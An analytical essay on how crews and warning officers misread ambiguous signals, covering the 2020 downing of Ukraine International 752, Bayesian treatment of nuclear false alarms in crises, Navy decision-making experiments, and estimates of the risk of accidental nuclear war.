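Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian forces expected a counterstrike, but Tehran's main airport stayed open. Hours later, a Revolutionary Guard missile battery shot down a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from there.

The Iranian air defence battery that shot down the Ukrainian airliner had moved at 04:54 that morning, and its crew did not realign the radar correctly. Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, reports that the radar's bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The radar detected a real aircraft, but the error made the departing airliner seem to be coming from a completely different direction. According to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down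 Ukrainian jet*, the operator appears to have mistaken the airliner for a missile.

The operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without clear authorization. The head of the Guards' aerospace force said a few days later that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's investigators called the misalignment the start of a "hazard chain" (quoted by DW) and concluded that the battery would not have targeted the plane if any link had been missing.

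Four other flights had taken off safely between the battery's move and 05:39, according to FlightGlobal, so misalignment alone does not explain why this plane was hit. Each of those flights was also a missed chance to notice the fault, since anyone comparing the radar picture with the departures would have found airliners in the wrong places.

Nearly everything known about the missile battery comes from Iran, which admitted shooting down the plane only after Canada had announced that an Iranian missile was responsible. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* found no evidence that senior Iranian officials had planned the attack, but blamed them for keeping the airspace open.

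### Other cases, including the 2026 Iran war

In July 2014 a missile also destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. A Dutch court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken it for a Ukrainian military plane. In December 2024 Russian air defenses, on watch for Ukrainian drones, hit an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny, and 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan.

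The war that began in February 2026 has produced at least one clear misidentification, though of a fighter jet rather than an airliner. An American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, but its pilot ejected and survived. Euronews' *US military says downed F-16 'incorrectly targeted' by own side* (2026) reported that the US military acknowledged its own side had "incorrectly targeted" the jet. Iran's military command had already blamed a missile from another F-16, according to Xinhua's *Iran says U.S. fighter jet downed by friendly fire* (2026).

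Two incidents involving airliners in 2026 are less comparable. Iran's civil aviation authority has released footage that it says shows an air strike on an Iran Air passenger plane on 3 March (CNN Indonesia, *Teheran Rilis Rekaman Serangan Udara terhadap Pesawat Sipil Iran Air*, 2026), but it is not clear that anyone mistook the plane for something else. In October, Israel prepared to shoot down a FlyDubai airliner after a real emergency on board, in which someone attacked the captain in the cockpit, according to CBS News' *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain*.

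### Why these crews fired

| | Korean Air Lines 007 | Iran Air 655 | Ukraine International 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor output | One track near a known American spy plane | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A real aircraft on a bearing 107 degrees wrong |
| Human reading | An American RC-135 | A descending Iranian F-14 | Probably an incoming missile |
| Time available | About two hours, but under ten minutes in the final crossing | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian commander |
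| Checks skipped | A radio call and a close look at the plane's type | The altitude readout and a question to *Sides* | Correct alignment and clear permission to fire |

In most of the nuclear false alarms, a second sensor could show that nothing was there. That check would not have helped the crews who shot down airliners, because every radar would have confirmed that there was an aircraft. They had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, which takes longer and depends more on what the crew already expects.

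In the Moorestown false alarm of 1962, waiting a few minutes exposed the mistake. But officers on Sakhalin thought they would lose their chance to fire if they waited, because the plane was about to leave Soviet airspace. Officers on *Vincennes* thought the same because the plane was getting too close to the ship.

Authority to fire was much lower in the chain of command than for nuclear missiles. A general on Sakhalin, a ship's captain and a battery operator could each start an attack without asking a head of government. But referring the decision to a superior doesn't help much if the superior has no new information. The regional commander approved Captain Rogers's plan, but he had no usable live data link and could not check the aircraft's identification. Control of a weapon at a low level also doesn't always lead to its use. In 1962, the officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 had a nuclear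 torpedo and did not fire it.

How sure a commander should be before firing may depend most on the stakes. A captain who thinks that missing an attack would be as bad as destroying an innocent plane should fire once the odds of an attack are better than even. If a mistaken nuclear launch would be 1,000 times as bad as a delayed response, a leader should wait until the odds of a real attack reach 1,000 to 1. Carlson's view of the F-14 implies that Rogers should also have required higher odds, because waiting would have put his ship at less risk than he feared.

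These cases are also poor evidence of how often such errors lead to firing, because they are famous for having ended that way. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges in the month before Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down, without destroying an airliner.

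## How tension changes the reading of an ambiguous signal

The crews who shot down the three airliners were all on the lookout for an enemy before the aircraft appeared. An expectation like that can change how people read an ambiguous signal in four ways. It raises the prior probability of an attack. It lowers the threshold for acting, because waiting seems more dangerous. It can rule out innocent explanations that people would normally consider. And when time is short, it can lead them to look mainly for evidence of what they already fear, which is the only one of the four effects that is necessarily an error of reasoning.

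### The same alarm on a quiet night and in a crisis

Suppose a warning system is certain to detect an attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm is then 1,000 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one (a likelihood ratio of 1,000). How likely an attack is after the alarm still depends on how likely it was before, as the table shows.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
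|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 99 percent |

The sensor is equally accurate in every row. An officer who dismisses the alarm on a quiet night and believes it in a crisis isn't necessarily panicking, because both conclusions are correct if the officer's prior estimates of the chance of an attack are correct.

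Nobody can measure the prior. Suppose the real chance of an attack tonight is 1 in 10,000, but a month of threats and troop movements has convinced the officer that it is 1 in 100. He will think an attack 91 percent likely when the right figure is 9 percent. Testing the equipment won't reveal the mistake, because the equipment is working as well as ever.

### When waiting seems the greater risk

Even with a prior of 1 in 10, the alarm in the table gives odds of only about 111 to 1 that an attack is real. A leader who thinks a mistaken launch would be 1,000 times as bad as a delayed response should still wait. A high threshold can therefore prevent a mistaken launch even when the prior is high, but a crisis can lower the threshold too.

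In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis found it hard to see how the kinds of mistakes that had led to earlier wars could lead to a nuclear one, since leaders knew how destructive it would be. But he thought that in the final stages of a deep conflict, they might come to see war as inevitable and striking first as the only way to limit the damage. Austria and Germany went to war in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at 50 percent and its navy expected to lose half its forces. These governments accepted poor odds because the alternative looked worse, though none of them risked nuclear retaliation.

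Suppose the leader who wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 now believes there is a 90 percent chance of nuclear war within days, whatever he does. He would then think there is only a 10 percent chance that a mistaken launch would start a war that would not have happened anyway. The expected harm of the mistake is a tenth of what it was, so the odds he requires fall to 100 to 1, and the alarm that gave odds of 111 to 1 is now enough. His reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the 90 percent being right. Jervis warned that it may be impossible to establish another state's intentions even afterwards, with all the records open.

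Soviet planners considered building a lower threshold for launch into the command system. According to Podvig, documents from the 1980s describe a mode in which the reserve command post would automatically order a launch once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The leaders would have switched this mode on only in a "threatening period", and would have told the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated this way. A false alarm alone could not have triggered a launch, because the mode still required explosions. But it would have removed a human judgment during a crisis, when an accidental explosion would have been easiest to mistake for an attack.

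### When only an attack seems to fit

At Volk Field in 1962, pilots thought a klaxon meant war had begun, partly because they knew there would be no drills. Suppose drills normally set off a klaxon on one day in 30, faults set it off on one day in 10,000, and an attack is certain to set it off. Hearing the klaxon then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 30. If commanders ban drills, it multiplies them by 10,000. A crew that put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 before hearing the klaxon should then think an attack about ten times as likely as not.

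This is correct only if faults are still as rare as before. Suppose technicians have rewired the alarm in a hurry and it now goes off by mistake on one day in 500. The odds are then about 2 to 1 against an attack. The crew has overestimated the odds of an attack by a factor of 20, because the alert that ruled out drills also made faults more common.

Tension doesn't always make a signal more convincing, since a government that disperses its bombers during a crisis may only be protecting them.

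Asking the other side also becomes less useful. In 1973 Kissinger cleared up one scare by speaking to the Soviet ambassador. Chatham House, a London research institute, observes in an analysis of miscommunication between nuclear states that adversaries talk less in a crisis and that their messages become more ambiguous and hostile. When relations are very bad, they are "primed to assume the worst", so even honest messages may fail. This suspicion is partly reasonable, because a government that was attacking would also deny it. If an attacker and an innocent government are equally likely to issue a denial, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of an attack. A useful answer has to include something that the government asking can check.

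### Seeing what one expects

Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the data are ambiguous and when they are confident in their expectations. One of his examples was an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed participants a series of playing cards, some with the wrong color for their suit. Participants needed more information to recognize the altered cards, and at first they sometimes took them for normal ones. Once they had found slight support for a wrong guess, it was very hard to change their minds.

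In peacetime, a warning officer expects malfunctions and so recognizes them quickly, which helps him dismiss false alarms. In a crisis he may come to expect an attack instead, and the same habit of seeing what he expects will then make him more likely to believe a false alarm.

Jervis thought it could be rational to fit new information to existing beliefs. Doing so can lead to mistakes. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, but he crossed out his first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and missed the discovery of Neptune. But a scientist who gave up a good theory over every odd reading would make no progress. Governments also have a reason not to take reassuring evidence at face value, since it may be meant to deceive them. Jervis even doubted that people who had been right were more open-minded than those who had been wrong. Winston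 Churchill, for example, did not examine each Nazi action to see whether the appeasers could explain it better than he could.

An officer who expects an attack makes a clear mistake if he counts that expectation twice, first in his prior odds and again when he judges the evidence. Suppose he puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 100 and then sees three ambiguous details, each just as likely without an attack as with one. They should leave the odds unchanged. If fear leads him to treat each detail as evidence, five times as likely with an attack as without one, he will multiply the odds by 125 and conclude that an attack is slightly more likely than not.

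### The Navy's experiments

It is hard to tell from history how often tension distorts judgment. As Jervis pointed out, someone who thinks an event is 90 percent likely is not proved wrong if it fails to happen once. Experiments can avoid part of this problem because researchers can run the same situation many times.

The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the program's baseline experiment, which tested six pairs of experienced officers acting as a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Each pair went through four simulated coastal patrols of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention. Most of the information was ambiguous. For example, officers usually treated an aircraft above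 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly between those heights. A full judgment would have drawn on about 12 such variables.

The pairs averaged 14 errors serious enough to risk lives or major political embarrassment, and they took only about half of the actions that their rules required. Most of the errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship against an aircraft already close enough to fire. Hutchins and colleagues counted only two wrongful attacks in all 24 runs. They counted as errors because the officers had skipped identification or a warning, and the aircraft may have been proper targets. Overloaded officers were therefore more likely to repeat the *Stark*'s mistake than the *Vincennes*'s. The *Stark*'s captain did not fire on the jet that hit his ship. But every scenario was busy and ambiguous, so the experiment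 cannot show how much the pressure added compared with calm conditions.

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported that time pressure and ambiguity in the baseline tests had increased confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Officers sometimes kept their first judgment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever new data arrived. They also judged aircraft by old intelligence or by what similar aircraft had done. In an earlier analysis of how such officers assess a situation, 87 percent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to familiar patterns, and 12 percent involved working out a new explanation. Matching patterns is fast and usually works, but it is a poor way to notice that a situation is new.

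Morrison and colleagues then tested a display that showed each aircraft's altitude history. One panel listed the evidence for and against the current view of the aircraft, with the assumptions behind that view. Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with the display and two without it. With it, they identified more of the important contacts early and more often defended themselves in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or lock their radar onto more aircraft, so they apparently recognized danger better without becoming more provocative. The experiment could not separate the effects of individual panels, and both captains and tactical action officers looked more at the basic data and altitude history than at the list of conflicting evidence.

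### Training officers to doubt a conclusion

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, addressed one-sided searching more directly. They taught officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball showed their conclusion was wrong, although every observation was accurate. The officers had to explain how both could be true. They were then told that this explanation was wrong too, and had to find another. The exercise gives people practice in finding the innocent explanations they tend to rule out in a crisis. It can also help them find hostile explanations for behavior that looks harmless.

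In tests of the training at two Navy schools, officers watched a simulated patrol that stopped three times so they could write down their judgments. The standard for accuracy was the opinion of the retired officer who had designed the scenarios.

| | Newport | Monterey |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 trained and 20 untrained | 35, tested before and after training |
| Length of training | 90 minutes | Two sessions of two hours |
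| Items of conflicting evidence found at each stop | 0.9 untrained, 1.4 trained | 1.6 before, 2.6 after |
| Agreement with the expert in one scenario | 43 percent untrained, 77 percent trained | 60 percent before, 81 percent after |

At each school, accuracy improved in one of the two scenarios and did not change in the other. At Newport, it improved in the scenario where aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely to judge the aircraft hostile, while trained officers and the expert were more inclined to offer help with the search. The training did not make officers less confident, and at Newport it raised the share who planned in advance what would make them open fire from 6 percent to 13 percent.

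These results are encouraging, but the officers wrote their answers while the simulation was stopped. The training helped them find conflicting evidence when someone asked for it and gave them time. It is less clear whether they would have looked for it with an aircraft two minutes away.

Cohen and colleagues also object to using Bayes' rule as a model of good decisions. An officer cannot easily plan for an aircraft that is "70 percent hostile", and averaging conflicting evidence may hide the conflict, which is the most useful thing about it. Experienced officers often treat a conflict as a sign that one of their assumptions is wrong, and try to find out which one. This is a good objection to making people calculate odds in a combat center. The calculation is still useful for showing how much an alarm should count, and for spotting a conclusion that depends almost entirely on the prior.

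### When tension makes people check harder

Fear of a mistake can be as strong as fear of an attack. In one real incident that Cohen and colleagues describe, an aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering electronic requests to identify itself. These signs suggested an attack, but the aircraft was flying slowly. The ship's air defense officer made himself look for a hostile explanation. A pilot searching for the ship by eye would have flown a search pattern, but this one was flying straight. A pilot who already knew where the ship was would have flown directly toward it, but the aircraft was slightly off that course. A radar search would have given off signals, but there were none. The only other possibility the officer could think of was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which he found implausible. He held his fire but aimed the ship's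 fire control radar at the aircraft as a warning, and it immediately identified itself as friendly.

In another case, two Iranian fighters circled near their base in widening loops and repeatedly locked their radar onto an American cruiser. The captain already had grounds to fire under his rules of engagement. He readied the ship's defenses but waited, because he could not see why attackers would circle in broad daylight. He concluded that the pilots were harassing him.

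Both officers became more careful in a tense situation. The two cases come from interviews about nine incidents, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The officers also had time to think. Cohen and colleagues found that experienced officers create some of that time themselves. Less experienced officers tended to stop thinking and get ready to shoot once their ship was within the textbook range of the other side's weapons. More experienced officers asked at what range that enemy had fired in the past, and what the pilot would have to do before firing.

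They argue that people should think longer when a mistake would be serious, the situation is unfamiliar and it is safe to wait. A nuclear alarm easily meets the first two conditions, but a leader who fears losing his missiles or his ability to give orders may believe that any delay is too dangerous.

Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) that people in a crisis use mental shortcuts and often rely on "gut feeling". Petrov's gut feeling was that his alarm was false, but an officer who had spent years studying surprise attacks instead of improving warning software might have felt the opposite. Relying on intuition under pressure therefore does not by itself make people more likely to believe an alarm.

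### Expecting war only after a long crisis

Petrov's disbelief also reflected the wider Soviet expectation that a nuclear war would come only after a long crisis. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union expected to have time to get ready, so it kept no nuclear-armed bombers in the air and stored its shorter-range nuclear weapons apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

This protects very well against a false alarm on an ordinary day, but it does so by moving the expected danger to other days. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack over ten years at 1 in 100. If an attack is equally likely on any day, the chance on each day is 1 in 365,000. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise that chance to about 1 in 370, and he would rightly suspect a malfunction.

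Now suppose he is sure that an attack could come only during a crisis, and that the decade has 30 days of crisis. On every other day the chance is zero, so he will dismiss any alarm on those days, including a real one. On each day of crisis the chance is 1 in 3,000, and the same alarm raises it to 1 in 4. He thinks an attack during the decade is no more likely than before, but after an alarm in a crisis he puts the chance of an attack about 90 times higher than if he had spread the risk evenly.

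The rule also requires someone to decide when the crisis has begun. In September 1983 Petrov did not think it had, but another officer could have looked at that year's events and decided that a long crisis was already under way.

Petrov's distrust of the new satellite system would have been just as useful in a crisis, because distrust based on a sensor's record does not disappear when relations get worse. Podvig finds that Soviet operators generally regarded their warning systems as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals with that in mind.

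In February 2025, Podvig wrote that hostility between the United States and Russia was more intense than at any time since the Cuban crisis. He saw some evidence that the danger of escalation over Ukraine had made all sides more cautious in assessing the situation. But he thought the potential for a catastrophic misunderstanding was higher than in decades, partly because Russia, and to some extent the West, seemed willing to use the risk of escalation to manage the conflict. A nuclear threat made for that purpose may persuade the other government to hold back, but it also gives that government's warning officers a reason to take the next alarm more seriously.

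## How close the near misses came to war

On 25 January 1995, when relations between Russia and the West were fairly calm, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket climbed toward the North Pole, reaching a height of about 1,500 km. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the warning system appears to have raised an alarm.

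Norway had announced the launch in advance, notifying 35 countries on 16 January, according to Alan Phillips's list for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Phillips writes that the notice apparently reached the Russian Defense Ministry but not the warning system's duty officers. Podvig also thinks a lost notice is the most likely explanation, and adds that the rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any launched from the site before. In Phillips's account, the rocket seemed at first to be five minutes from Moscow, and the radars took up to five minutes to establish that it would land outside Russia, by which time a real missile might have arrived.

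The episode is famous because President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his Cheget, the portable terminal, or "nuclear suitcase", that connects Russian leaders to the nuclear command system. Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin saw a demonstration of his terminal the day after the launch. Early press reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

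Even with the terminals on, standard procedure would have allowed Yeltsin to give only the preliminary command, and there is no account of him giving it. Yet Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Russian and American missile crews have each come close to launching twice since the late 1970s. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) treat 1995 as the only known occasion when a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to a warning, although if Podvig is right, there may have been no such occasion.

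### Luck or safeguards

Chatham House concluded in 2014 that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", and that individuals had averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas also thinks luck was decisive in some cases, meaning that nobody's control produced the good outcome. He warns that governments become overconfident when they mistake such outcomes for proof of control.

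Tertrais (2017) disagrees in *"On the brink"—really?*, where he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were prudent, and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Podvig agrees in part. He calls the danger of the September 1983 alarm "somewhat exaggerated" and thinks the Soviet Union's most important protection was its decision not to rely on launch on warning. But he accepts Scott Sagan's point that secrecy makes it hard for nuclear organizations to learn from their mistakes. Nobody has kept a systematic account of Soviet and Russian incidents, so he cannot tell whether the institutions learned anything.

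One way to separate luck from safeguards is to ask whether what stopped one error would also have stopped a different one. The direct sensor lines that showed the 1979 attack warning was false would work against almost any fault in NORAD's computers. By that test, the senseless numbers that helped officers in June 1980 were luck. The 1968 bomber crash near Thule also failed to set off a nuclear explosion by luck. Both sides of the dispute therefore have real examples. The evidence for disobedience is weaker, since Petrov's commander said Petrov had followed his instructions.

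Some safeguards would also have been weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general estimate of how likely an attack was). Signs of attack from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, tension could count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to complete the warning. Because NORAD feared sabotage and jamming, it also counted an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Blair (2014), drawing on General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, adds that a President in a crisis would have needed far more will to withhold an attack than to authorize one.

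### The main cases compared

The table leaves out the airliners because the crews who fired on them were not judging a report of a nuclear attack. "Acute" means an open confrontation in which governments feared war within days.

| Case | Technical error | Tension | Highest step reached | What caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | None known | Acute | A senior officer's worry | Later explanations |
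| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Moderate | NORAD's top alarm level | No predicted impact points |
| Lost lines, 1961 | One fault cut every line | High | Half of SAC's bombers ready to take off | Restored lines, perhaps a B-52 crew |
| Volk Field, 1962 | Miswired alarm | Acute | Nuclear-armed interceptors started engines | A telephone call |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | None known | Acute | Captain probably called for a nuclear torpedo | Disputed |
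| Moorestown, 1962 | Test tape and a satellite | Acute | Alert across NORAD | No explosion at the predicted time |
| Laredo, 1962 | Satellite taken for two missiles | Acute, but easing | Report to NORAD's commander | No impact |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Radio noise from the sun | Moderate | SAC readied more aircraft | Space weather forecasters |
| Kincheloe, 1973 | Klaxon set off by workmen | High | Bomber crews started engines | The command post |
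| Soviet radar, 1978 | Training data | Moderate | Alarm at the General Staff | The early-warning army |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulation on live displays | Moderate | Threat assessment conference, fighters in the air | Direct sensor data |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Failing chip | High | Threat assessment conference, bomber engines started | Direct sensor data, senseless numbers |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | High | Possibly the General Staff | Operators' pictures and Petrov's judgement |
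| Able Archer, 1983 | None known | High | Some Soviet aircraft armed | No single check known |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | None, but a lost notice | Low | A Moscow command center, perhaps Yeltsin | The radar track |

The warnings at Moorestown and Laredo were the only missile warnings that came during an acute crisis, and they were of one missile and two missiles respectively. Displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles in 1979 and 1980, when few people expected imminent war.

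There may have been a third such case. A Soviet satellite exploded in orbit on 24 October 1962. Phillips quotes the astronomer Bernard Lovell, who wrote in 1968 that the explosion led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was under way. If that is true, it was probably the most dangerous false alarm of the Cold War. But Phillips had no record of how NORAD reacted, because its logs for those dates were still secret. An alarm on that scale would probably have left evidence elsewhere, so Lovell's account is doubtful.

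No mass false alarm occurred during an acute crisis, so the record does not show whether the safeguards would have handled one. Suppose a fault that fills the screens with missiles occurs at random once in five years. The chance that it falls within a particular 30-day crisis is about 1 in 60, so one would expect no such alarm even if the safeguards were poor. RAND notes that analysts generally assume a mistaken launch is more likely in a crisis. This is very plausible, but the table contains hardly any direct tests of it.

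### Attempts at a number

In the simplest calculation, Phillips assumed that each of 20 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of surviving all of them was then 82 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times). The result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 100 figure, which is only an illustration. At 1 in 1,000 the chance of survival is 98 percent, and at 1 in 10 it is 12 percent.

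The incidents also differ greatly in seriousness. Phillips's list includes the bear at Duluth and a false warning from a spy. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA, had a telephone signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. The CIA received it on 2 November 1962, 11 days after the Soviet authorities had arrested him. Eleven of the incidents happened during the Cuban crisis and were not independent, since they all depended on the restraint of the same few leaders.

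Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the warning process in *Accidental Nuclear War* and concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh (1985) had built a similar model in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980.

Time matters most in these models. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted them, assumed that if staff need *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and a leader has *w* minutes to decide, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is:

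share unresolved = e^(−w/y)

Their central value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. At that value, a Russian leader with 16 minutes to decide about land-based missiles would reach the deadline with the alarm unresolved 1 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an American leader with 3.25 minutes to decide about submarine missiles. Wallace and colleagues' 50 percent figure is therefore very sensitive to flight times. It is also the chance of a severe alarm, not of a war, because a leader could still choose to wait.

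Barrett and colleagues then estimated the chance of war with a fault tree, a diagram of which failures must combine to produce a disaster. In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, then a missile attack conference, and then a leader who decides to launch. In a crisis, one unresolved alarm from a single sensor can be enough to involve the leader. The average estimate was a 2 percent chance per year of a mistaken American or Russian launch, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The average falls to 1 percent if a launch in calm times is assumed to be impossible.

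The estimate for calm times can be roughly reproduced. In the model, the two countries together have about 1.7 threat assessments a year, or 63 over 37 years. Barrett and colleagues used a formula that gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for an event that has never happened in *n* opportunities, so the chance that a threat assessment goes further is about 1 in 65. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) applies the same formula to the leader's decision, with the Norwegian rocket as the only case, which gives a 1 in 3 chance of launch. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and 1/3 gives about 0.9 percent a year.

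Halving the number of threat assessments barely changes this answer, because 32 past cases are less reassuring than 63. In the full model, fewer false alarms reduce the risk, but less than proportionally. If Yeltsin never considered launching in 1995, *n* is zero and the leader's estimated chance of launching rises from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. The estimate rises even though the incident was less serious, because the formula then has one fewer case of a leader considering a launch and deciding against it.

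Barrett and colleagues had no cases of a leader deciding whether to launch during a crisis, so they treated every chance of launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Their model has a crisis about once in 40 years on average. An annual risk of 1 percent from crises alone therefore implies that each crisis has very roughly a one in three chance of ending in a mistaken launch. That figure is remarkably high, and it rests on an assumption made for lack of data. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, its median estimate of the annual risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have more time.

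The engineer Martin Hellman estimates the risk of a full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent a year. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he argues that 10 percent is too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years would then have been less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he says that 1,000 years would include about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and that at least one of them would probably go nuclear.

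Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, which participants disagreed about widely. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy put the nuclear risk at 1 in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's figures give an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, and Bundy's gives 0.015 percent. If each of the 15 crises carried the risk Bundy estimated, the chance of any of them going nuclear would be only 14 percent, and Hellman's lower limit would not hold.

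Hellman also suggests a 25 percent chance that B-59 would have fired its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. Two men's opinions cannot support such a figure, especially when witnesses disagree about what happened.

Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered crises, accidents and conventional wars as routes to nuclear war, and put the chance of such a war over 66 years above 50 percent, which is also about 1 percent a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who knew only that 66 years had passed without a nuclear war, and who began by treating every annual risk as equally likely, would estimate about 1.5 percent.

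Newer work shows that experts disagree widely when they consider particular crises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 specialists and skilled forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises might escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such a war would be 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Expertise in nuclear policy made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was.

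### Learning from disasters that did not happen

Hellman's best argument for studying near misses is the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tire ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. But its tires had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Counting these partial failures could have revealed the danger before the crash.

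Lists of nuclear near misses are a much worse sample than the record of Concorde's tire failures. Airlines recorded tire failures on ordinary flights, so engineers could count them, whereas people chose the near misses for being alarming. Other cases that were just as bad may still be secret. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, though Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. It is unclear, then, whether the published cases make the danger look larger or smaller than it was.

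The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 1,000 worlds each run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war every year, and another 1,000 run a risk of 0.01 percent. After 70 years, about 495 of the dangerous worlds and 993 of the safe ones will have had no nuclear war. Seventy years without one therefore favors the lower risk by only about two to one.

Some philosophers argue that if a war would have left nobody to study it, the absence of war should not count as evidence, because no observer could have found anything else. This would also undermine Hellman's argument against a risk of 10 percent. But the objection has limited force, since many nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors, and after a small one historians would survive almost everywhere.

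The steps that false alarms did reach are better evidence. In the NORAD figures for 1977 to 1983 that Barrett and colleagues used, 999 missile display conferences led to six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference, so about one alarm in 170 went up a step. If the same share of threat assessment conferences had led to a missile attack conference, the United States would have held one by mistake about once in 200 years. But those seven years included no crisis like that of October 1962, and in such a crisis officers would have had more reason to pass an alarm upward.

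## Whether more reliable warning makes rare false alarms more dangerous

Soviet operators distrusted their warning systems because the systems often failed, and Podvig lists that poor record among the things that kept false alarms from doing harm. If he is right, repairing the systems might have made the remaining false alarms more dangerous, because people who rarely see a false alarm might be more likely to believe one.

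### Belief after an alarm, and total danger

The table is for a hypothetical system that detects 99 percent of attacks. The assumed chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 on an ordinary day and 1 in 100 on a day of crisis.

| Chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack | Belief in an attack after an alarm, ordinary day | Belief in an attack after an alarm, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 percent | 50 percent |
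| 1 in 1,000 | 9 percent | 91 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91 percent | 99.9 percent |

On an ordinary day, an officer with the worst of these systems should assume that an alarm is false. An officer with the best one should assume that it is real. But the best system also gives a false alarm only about once in 270 years, compared with three or four times a year for the worst. So the higher belief is not a danger in itself. What matters for total danger is a product:

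mistaken responses per year = false alarms per year × chance of acting on each one

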